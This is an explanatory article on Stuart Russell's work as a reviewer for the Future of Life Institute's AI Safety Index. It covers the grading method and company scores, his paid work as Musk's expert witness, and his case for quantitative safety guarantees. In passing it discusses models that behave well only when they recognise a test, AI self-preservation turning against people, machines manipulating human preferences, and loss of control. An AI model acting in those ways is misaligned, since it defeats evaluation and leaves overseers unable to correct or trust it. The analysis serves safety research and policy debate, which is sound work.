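# Stuart Russell's verdict on leading AI companies as a reviewer for the AI Safety Index

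## What is the AI Safety Index, and what part does Russell play in it?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which more than 1,500 universities use. He directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. He sits on the panel of outside experts who grade AI companies for the AI Safety Index, a recurring report card on safety. He was a reviewer for all four editions so far (December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026) and supplied a public comment for each. In the best known of these comments, from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), he said that nothing the companies were doing provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety".

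The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI, publishes the Index. FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited the first panel. That panel graded six companies, and the latest graded nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in the first two editions), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the European company Mistral. Each panel has had six to eight members. Besides Russell, every panel has included three people: David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal; Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who works on ecological risk and responsible AI; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode.

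### How the panel arrives at a grade

FLI's staff gather the evidence that the reviewers judge. For the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026), staff collected material up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: the technical documents that companies release with their models, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results, and press investigations. Staff also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outsiders test a model before release.

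Staff then sort the evidence under indicators, each covering one practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its models or how it scores on a particular safety benchmark. The July 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (published policies saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety, the domain closest to Russell's own concern, covers a company's plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as humans. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its own safety research, and the help it gives to outside researchers.

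Reviewers receive the evidence in grading sheets and give every company a letter grade in each domain they review. The standards are absolute, so being ahead of rivals doesn't raise a company's grade, and every company can fail. For risk assessment, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reserved an A for comprehensive assessments that give a detailed understanding of all the risks, with external verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the risk, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the absence of a control strategy as decisive while another gives as much weight to published research.

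The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus moves the number by 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain to get a domain score. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, as FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) specified for the July 2025 edition. FLI then converts scores back into letters, apparently by rounding down, since all the published pairs of scores and letters fit that rule. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 in July 2026 is a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

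The table shows the results for five companies. The December 2024 column comes from the Future of Life Institute's original one-page scorecard, and the December 2025 column comes from its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company and grade | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overall | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, overall | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
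| Google DeepMind, overall | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta, overall | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI, overall | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Anthropic, existential safety | – | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI, existential safety | – | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind, existential safety | – | D- | D | D |
| Meta, existential safety | – | F | F | F |
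| xAI, existential safety | – | F | F | F |

The text of the July 2026 report disagrees with its scorecard in two places. OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the scorecard. The highest grade for existential safety is C- in the text but D+ in the scorecard. The table follows the scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's web version also gives OpenAI a C, because under the rounding rule a C+ starts at 2.30 and OpenAI scored 2.28.

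The first edition graded a similar domain, called "existential safety strategy", using partly different indicators. Anthropic received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, OpenAI a D-, and Meta and xAI an F each. Over nineteen months, overall grades rose for four of the five companies, while grades for existential safety hardly changed.

### How little existential safety counts

Anthropic's marks for July 2026 show why those two trends can coexist. Its six letters were C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. Converted into numbers, they average

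(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55.

The published figure is 2.66 because FLI averages the domain scores before rounding them down to letter grades. Without existential safety, the other five letter grades average 14.0 ÷ 5 = 2.80, which would be a B-, so the company's weakest domain lowers its letter-grade average by a quarter of a point.

To learn what the panel thinks about the danger that most worries Russell, readers have to look at the grade for existential safety, not the overall grade. Anthropic's D+ in that domain stands for a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. If every reviewer had given it an F instead, its overall score would have fallen by a sixth of that, between 0.22 and 0.28, to roughly 2.4, which is still a C+. A company could therefore have no plan for controlling an AI more capable than people and keep the highest overall grade that any company has received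 in the Index.

Even the D+ may be too high. The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and placed them above the other companies only for their record of research and their support for outside researchers. Companies get credit for those activities under two of the domain's four indicators.

Another weakness, which affects all six domains, is that companies control most of what FLI can see. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Grades may therefore reflect how much a company discloses and how well it documents its practices, as well as the practices themselves. The Index has no indicator for spending on protecting models from theft,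 because firms rarely disclose it, and safety culture is hard to document at all. FLI also thinks that its current-harms domain understates real harm, since benchmarks miss such things as wrongful deaths and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health.

### What belongs to Russell and what belongs to the panel

The table does not show Russell's own grades. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, and not every reviewer grades every domain. In 2024 FLI chose a subset of the panel to grade existential safety strategy and did not name its members. Readers can't work out Russell's grades from the averages either, unless an average is exactly zero, which means that every reviewer who graded the domain gave an F. Zhipu AI received a zero for existential safety strategy in December 2024, so if Russell graded that domain, he gave Zhipu AI an F. Readers can't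 infer his grades for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind this way.

The reports also quote reviewers without naming them, and crediting these remarks to Russell would be a guess, even though some sound like him. In the 2024 report, one reviewer "emphasized the need to move toward logical or quantitative guarantees of safety", which is close to Russell's own published comment. But at least four people graded each domain, and any of those who graded this one could have written it. The same is true of a much-quoted line from July 2025, that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling human-level AI.

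Russell also comments on the companies under his own name. In December 2024 he said their safety work was not yet very effective and offered no quantitative guarantees. In July 2025 he called some of their efforts token and said none were sufficient. In December 2025 he asked for proof that companies could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI below a stated number. In July 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he acknowledged that the industry does good safety work but accused companies of backing away from earlier commitments.

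Only the first comment refers to the Index's findings, and Russell cites no letter grade and names no company in any of the four. The press coverage adds no grade either. TIME quoted from the December 2024 statement, and Axios reported his remarks at a UN conference in July 2026 about how AI systems behaved in tests. Russell has publicly judged the industry as a whole but has not published a ranking of companies, and these statements don't support a claim that he gave any of them a D.

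### How independent are the reviewers?

FLI responds to doubts about the panel by saying it selects members for "domain expertise and absence of conflicts of interest". In 2024 it made a more modest claim, saying that it favoured academics and nonprofit leaders "to minimize potential conflicts of interest" and that the reviewers were volunteers. Both statements seem to respond to concern about money from the AI industry, and choosing reviewers from universities and nonprofits does address much of that concern.

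Bias from political conviction is harder to screen out, because FLI promotes a policy alongside the grades. In the July 2025 edition, Tegmark said that the findings showed self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that legally binding standards were the only solution. FLI's campaigning also affects the indicators. Under information sharing, companies earn credit for answering FLI's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Endorsing that statement is a political position more than a safety practice. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would make up about 3% of a company's overall grade, so they have little effect, though a company that disagrees with FLI's politics is still at a slight disadvantage.

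Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, raised the same issue about the reviewers. It noted that several are researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, naming Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. In March 2023, for example, Russell signed an open letter that asked developers to halt work on the most advanced AI for six months. FLI concedes that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

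A reviewer's prior worry about AI probably affects the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. A reviewer who thinks that losing control of AI is likely will ask more of a company's plan than one who thinks it unlikely, and a panel of sceptics might have raised some of the Ds for existential safety to Cs on the same evidence. It is less clear why such worry would lead a reviewer to favour Anthropic over Meta.

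Russell's biographies in the four editions list no position at FLI, though such short biographies cannot rule one out. Some of the reviewers have links to one another. Krueger's biography in the first edition describes him as a core academic member of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and those in the two 2025 editions describe him as an affiliated researcher there. His July 2026 biography does not mention the centre. Jessica Newman, a reviewer in the first three editions, also works at Berkeley, but at a separate centre for cybersecurity. Such links are common in a small field and imply nothing improper. They do make the panel's averages slightly less reliable, because averaging reduces errors only to the extent that reviewers make them independently.

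The most serious possible conflict of interest is Russell's work as an expert witness, hired by Elon Musk's lawyers. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. Musk also controls xAI, so Russell was working for the owner of one company that the panel grades in a case against another. His work on the case overlapped with the Index. PC Gamer dates his pre-trial testimony to 2 December 2025, the month of the third edition, and he testified at the trial on 4 May 2026, a month before grading began for the fourth.

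OpenAI filed a motion to keep Russell from testifying, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied much of the motion but barred his opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe or human extinction. On 30 April Musk's lawyer argued that this ruling covered only numerical estimates. The judge then excluded any mention of catastrophe or extinction. Her main reason was relevance, since the case concerned a charitable trust and was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". But NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which suggests that relevance was not her only reason.

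Russell's testimony to the jury was fairly general. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* lists the risks he described, including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also warned that the first company to build human-level AI would gain a large and growing lead. He saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks. His role did not include assessing OpenAI's internal safety policies, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), so his testimony contains no verdict on the company to compare with the panel's grade. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May, according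 to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Reports of the fee differ. SecurityWeek gives $5,000 an hour, while AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which reproduces live coverage by The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. At either rate, 40 hours of work would have cost Musk's side at least $160,000.

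Russell's biography in the July 2026 edition does not mention the case, and FLI repeated its phrase about the absence of conflicts for that edition. On an ordinary understanding of the phrase, a recent fee of this size from the owner of a graded company needed at least a line of disclosure. One reviewer can affect the scores only slightly, but many scores are close to a grade boundary. If all seven reviewers grade a domain, one of them can move a company's overall score by about 0.02 by changing one mark by a full letter, and by about 0.14 by doing so in all six domains. A shift of 0.02 would not change most companies' letters, though OpenAI missed a C+ by about that much. A shift of 0.14, up or down, could change the overall letter of seven of the nine companies. There is no evidence that Russell marked OpenAI down, and xAI, Musk's own company, fell to an F in the same edition. As long as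 individual grades stay confidential, outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion that he marked OpenAI down. His signed comments are easier to assess because they single out no company and anyone can check their argument.

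## What does Russell mean by a quantitative guarantee of safety?

A quantitative guarantee of safety is a justified numerical upper limit on the probability that a system causes a given harm. Regulators expect something similar from the builders of aircraft and nuclear reactors. Russell complains that AI companies have nothing comparable, despite their other safety work. He made this argument in December 2024, in four sentences that *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) quotes in full.

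Russell was surer of some claims than of others. He observed that the companies' safety work is not yet very effective and that none of it provides a quantitative guarantee. Any company could refute the second claim by producing such a guarantee. More tentatively, he said it does not "seem possible" to give guarantees for "giant black boxes trained on unimaginably vast quantities of data". He predicted without hedging that the task will get harder as systems grow. He was most cautious in his conclusion, saying it is "possible" that the current direction can never support the necessary guarantees, "in which case it's really a dead end".

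Russell had dropped this caution by July 2025, when Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, quoted him as saying that society was paying for superintelligent systems "over which we will inevitably lose control" and reported his call for a fundamental rethink. His earlier argument doesn't support the word "inevitably", because if nobody can put a limit on the probability of losing control, that probability is unknown, not necessarily 100%. He probably meant that we will lose control on the present course. That December, he told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that a safe superintelligence "can be done", but by a long and difficult path that the industry is not following.

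### Why a trained network resists a guarantee

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a US Senate forum that for most of AI's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, described each part mathematically and put the parts together. They could usually predict how the result would behave. A deep neural network, by contrast, is essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly nudges those numbers until the circuit performs well on a vast body of data. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. Engineers can read every number but mostly can't work out what the numbers mean, which is why Russell calls the network a black box.

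A language model's objectives are also unknown. A chess program pursues checkmate because a programmer defined that goal, but a language model learns to imitate people, who have goals of their own. Russell expects such a model to absorb human goals, and he sees no way to determine which ones or when they might come into play. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) argued that the simplest way to imitate a system that has goals is to have goals. He cited chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person and a "deviant" one for a machine. In New Delhi in November 2026, he extended the idea to self-preservation, saying that this instinct would give AI systems a reason, under a general threat, to act pre-emptively against people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). The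 imitation argument makes human-like goals plausible, but it can't establish that a particular model has them.

Companies rely mainly on tests to find out how their models behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, explains why this is not enough. Testers can show that a fault exists, but their failure to find one doesn't show that there is none. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

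A clean test result only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. Suppose testers put 10,000 randomly chosen requests to a model and every answer is harmless. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 3 requests in 10,000. That still allows for nearly 300 failures in every million answers, and the limit holds only if later requests resemble the ones in the sample.

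The main difficulty is ensuring that the test resembles real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Tests of AI models can fail to resemble real use in worse ways. Some users deliberately look for requests that defeat the safeguards. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Over long periods, the use of powerful AI will also create situations that no one has tested.

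Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining parts that they understand. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 uses will both fail only once in 100 million uses if their failures are independent. Engineers can show independence only if they know why each safeguard fails, and two networks trained on much the same text could easily fail in the same cases. Bridge building went through a change like the one Russell wants for AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

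### One in a hundred million

In December 2025, Russell said he was looking for proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Instead, he said, AI chief executives admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

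Russell described his limit as "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", but in interviews he derived it by setting the acceptable risk of extinction at least ten times lower than that of a reactor meltdown. He told Whitworth that if a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million is acceptable, the acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports one in a million for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction. In his Index comment, Russell
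 applies the limit to losing control of AI rather than to extinction. He connects the two by saying that after a loss of control, humanity's survival is out of its own hands.

His comment for the Index does not name the executives. Whitworth gives three executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk (in 2024) and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. "One in three" is harder to trace. The closest match is 30% for Musk, in the website Summify's machine-made summary of a podcast with Russell. Russell sometimes gives a figure as high as 50%, the top of the 5% to 50% range given by Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive.

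The executives' estimates aren't quite comparable to Russell's limit. His limit applies to each year, while their figures, as reported, cover no stated period. Their figures may also be conditional on building AGI. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, an article from the summer of 2026, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that executives put the chance of extinction at 10% to 50% if they succeed in building AGI.

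Converting both to yearly risks narrows the gap, but it remains enormous. A 10% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.2% a year, roughly 200,000 times Russell's limit. A 25% risk spread over ten years is about 3% a year, roughly 3 million times the limit. Russell's own multiples also vary with the time period used. Koch gives ten million, which comes from dividing a 10% risk with no stated period by a yearly limit. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which fits a yearly risk of about one in a thousand.

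The executives' numbers are personal guesses, and Russell's argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. To satisfy him, a company would have to show how it arrived at its number, not just announce a lower guess.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks the phrase "making AI safe" misleads researchers. In his 2024 talk, he compared this approach to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents safe for humanity. He would rather build systems that are safe by design.

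His own proposal is the assistance game, which he presented to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper he co-wrote and FLI helped to fund, introduced the idea. In the game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn this from what the person does and says, so it has a reason to ask, accept correction and leave alone whatever it is unsure about.

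It also has a reason to let people switch it off. If a machine estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its user, the average result of going ahead is (10 − 8) ÷ 2 = +1. If it lets the user decide, and the user stops it in the bad case, the average is (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = +5. The advantage of letting the user decide disappears once the machine is certain of the action's value, and it shrinks if the user often misjudges what is good for them.

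Real people do misjudge, and assistance games are still far from commercial use. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation needed to solve such games by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. By 2024 researchers had an assistant working in the video game Minecraft, but Russell said then that the method was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. Researchers had yet to work out how a machine should serve many people at once, or how to stop it from manipulating people into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. A machine can also learn only so much by watching people. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, even an infinite amount of most kinds of data fits several different sets of preferences. Russell may have become less hopeful since.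 The headline of an October 2026 article in The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, attributes that view to him.

An assistance game gives a machine good incentives but doesn't by itself produce a number.

### How guaranteed safe AI would produce a number

The 2024 paper that Russell co-wrote describes guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods that would produce a quantitative guarantee of safety. Tegmark of FLI and Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote it. Bengio sat with Russell on the first Index panel, so he too could have made the anonymous remark about "logical or quantitative guarantees" in the 2024 report.

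The methods have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, an AI system might control the inlet of a 100-litre tank and decide every minute how much water to let in.

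- **World model:** the level after a minute equals the level before, plus the water let in, minus whatever people draw off (zero or more).
- **Safety specification:** the level never exceeds 100 litres.
- **Verifier:** a short program adds each proposed inflow to the current level, and keeps the inlet shut if the total is above 100.

The tank starts with 100 litres or less, and no command that passes the check can raise the level above 100 litres in the next minute. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, which proves that the probability of an overflow is zero if the world model is right.

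The world model may be wrong, because a valve can stick or a gauge can give a wrong reading. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by showing that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets the specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If each step lasts a minute, a year has 525,600 steps, so to keep the yearly risk of overflow below one in a hundred million, ε must be below about two in a hundred trillion. Some doubt remains after the proof, but it now concerns assumptions that a regulator can read and challenge rather than a controller that nobody understands.

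The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where testers can calculate how much their tests have not covered when they stop.

The controller in the tank example could be a neural network of any size, because the proof relies only on the check. Dalrymple and colleagues say a guarantee is possible even if nobody can interpret the AI system. This seems to conflict with Russell's comment seven months later that guarantees don't seem possible with giant black boxes. The two positions are compatible if he meant networks that act without a verifier checking their actions first, as today's chatbots and agents do. The potential dead end would then be releasing networks based on tests, and companies could keep the networks if they changed that practice.

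Harm is hard to define, unlike overflow. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. A simpler proxy for harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises against it. The authors acknowledge that world models, specifications and large-scale verification pose serious technical problems. Some of their early targets are much narrower, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

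### Proof before release

Russell's policy, which amounts to licensing, follows from the same argument. He told the Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they can release it, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

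Since "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell would start with "red lines", behaviour that is plainly unacceptable and fairly easy to define. His examples include an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross these lines, and a system that crossed one would have to come off the market. Russell told the senators that meeting such requirements is necessary for safety but not sufficient. To stop developers who ignore the law, he also wants computer chips that run software only if it carries a proof that the chip can check.

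He thinks governments have to impose all this because no company can stop alone. At the same time, in India, he said that every chief executive of a leading AI company wants to "disarm" but can't do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives. Much of his evidence about the executives comes from private conversations that outsiders can't check. One executive, whom he won't name, told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case because it would make governments regulate.

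Russell told Gardels's magazine, Noema, that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever the others do. If the two men mean what they say, the problem is easier than a prisoner's dilemma, because they would keep to a joint halt as long as they could trust their rivals to do the same. A government could create that trust by inspecting all the companies.

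He also thinks time is short. In the same interview, he described a point at which people have less time left before they lose control than they need to learn how to keep it. He said most people he talks to believe the world has passed that point. In New Delhi in November, he asked who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

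Russell says companies object that they could not comply with a rule requiring high confidence in a system's safety, and that China would then win. He replied in 2024 that the companies had caused this problem themselves by choosing a technology that nobody can call safe with high confidence. He compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator points out that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea, the breeders lobby to abolish the regulator.

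A strict rule of this kind would keep many of today's models off the market until their makers could guarantee their safety. Russell suggested that in the meantime the industry could sell what he calls a formal oracle, an AI system whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He said it could not lie or manipulate anyone, and that it would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still have enormous economic value.

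## Is the standard he sets a reasonable one?

Russell asks companies to justify their estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, and to show that the risk is below one in a hundred million a year. He presents that number as taken from nuclear power. Regulators' documents support his demand for a justification, but not his account of where the number comes from.

### The nuclear comparison

For new reactor designs, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of less than one core damage accident (roughly what people call a meltdown) in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and less than one large release of radioactive material in a million years. Even these goals are not strict requirements. The commissioners told staff that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, according to an NRC memorandum, and NRC's *New Reactors* describes them as a level of risk that the industry "should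 strive to meet".

Most reactors have an estimated core damage frequency below the goal. Dube (2009), in *White Paper on Options for Risk Metrics for New Reactors*, gave average estimates for the two main types of US reactor then in operation, and found that estimates for new designs were typically 10 to 1,000 times lower. A 2011 exhibit on the NRC's website, *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)*, lists figures for several new designs.

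| Goal or estimate | Yearly frequency per reactor | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal for core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Core damage, average operating pressurized-water reactor | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Core damage, average operating boiling-water reactor | 1 in 125,000 | 800 |
| NRC goal for large release | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Core damage, AP1000 design | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
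| Core damage, ABWR design | 1 in 5 million | 20 |
| Core damage, ESBWR design | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Only the ESBWR matches Russell's number. It is a boiling-water design that cools itself by gravity and natural circulation, and GE Vernova's *ESBWR passive safety* claims the lowest core damage frequency of any reactor of its generation. No utility has built one, so the figure is only a calculation.

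The meltdown risks that Russell has called acceptable don't match the NRC's goal either. The figure in Koch's column, one in a million a year, is the NRC's goal for a large release of radioactive material, not for a meltdown. The figure Russell gave Whitworth, one in ten million, is lower than the estimates for most new designs. Dube records that the NRC's commissioners rejected a core damage goal of even one in 100,000, which the industry had adopted for its own new designs, because they did not want to turn industry objectives into requirements.

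So "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" is wrong as it stands. In interviews, Russell sets the acceptable risk of extinction at one in a hundred million and allows a higher risk of a meltdown. That version is easier to defend, because extinction is far more than ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown. A yearly chance of one in a hundred million of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If a large release killed 10,000 people, a hundred reactors meeting the NRC's goal would together cause about one expected death a year. By that measure, Russell's limit is looser than the nuclear one, and counting the generations who would never be born would widen the gap.

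The nuclear figures apply to each reactor, but Russell doesn't say whether his limit applies to each AI system, each company or the whole world. If a hundred systems were each at the limit, and their risks were independent, the world would face a yearly risk of about one in a million.

This hardly matters for his complaint about the executives, because their estimates are far above all of these numbers. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times his limit and a hundred times the NRC's core damage goal. Even if the executives overestimate the danger a thousandfold, the risk is still a thousand times his limit.

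### Why testing can't reach the limit

Testers who see no failure in 10,000 random requests can say with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, after *n* years without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 3/*n*, provided that the rate is constant. To show that the yearly rate is below one in a hundred million, they would need 300 million years of operation without a loss of control, which is equivalent to running a million copies of an AI system for 300 years.

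Even that assumes the copies fail independently, though they all share the same faults. The testers also could not keep counting after the kind of failure Russell has in mind.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago with aircraft controls, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish such rates. They also rejected running several separately written programs side by side as a solution, since showing that the programs would fail independently would take a similarly impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation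 of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for a given time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again. Russell's limit is roughly one in a trillion per hour, some 900 times stricter than the aircraft target.

DO-178B, the software standard that the aviation industry adopted in 1992, requires more rigorous development and checking for code whose failure would do more harm. It does not rely on estimated software failure rates, and regulators did not demand them. Passengers therefore fly on aircraft whose software has no quantitative guarantee of the kind Russell wants. This weakens his argument from other industries, though perhaps less than it first appears, because engineers write flight software to a detailed specification and can trace each part of the code back to it, which nobody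 can do with a large neural network.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

If testing can't show that a system meets the limit, a company would need an argument from a model of how the system affects the world, as in proposals for guaranteed safe AI. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build a good enough model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a proof could start from. Even with the rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson notes that engineers have understood these limitations for decades and finds it puzzling that advocates of formal proof have mostly dismissed them.

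*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, is blunter about proofs that involve biology. It says they would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists can't yet explain much of the RNA in the human body. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the barriers are fundamental as well as practical. One of his results is that when a system has to check the meaning of its own outputs, even simplified forms of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

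Critics often cite the halting problem, the theorem that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Steve Omohundro, who developed a version of provably safe AI with Tegmark, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. That is a fair answer to Young too, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in cases designed to be easy. It works less well against Dickson, because engineers can't design biology to be verifiable. Another commenter, a self-described "great proponent" of programs that carry their own proofs, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

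Omohundro also had high hopes for AI that could prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD, which was expected in 2026. AI has since passed that level, so the main remaining obstacle is stating what to prove. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success in which an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add and wrote an ordinary program that did the same thing. That program could then be proved to add any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example. Unlike addition, "keeps people in control" has no exact definition.

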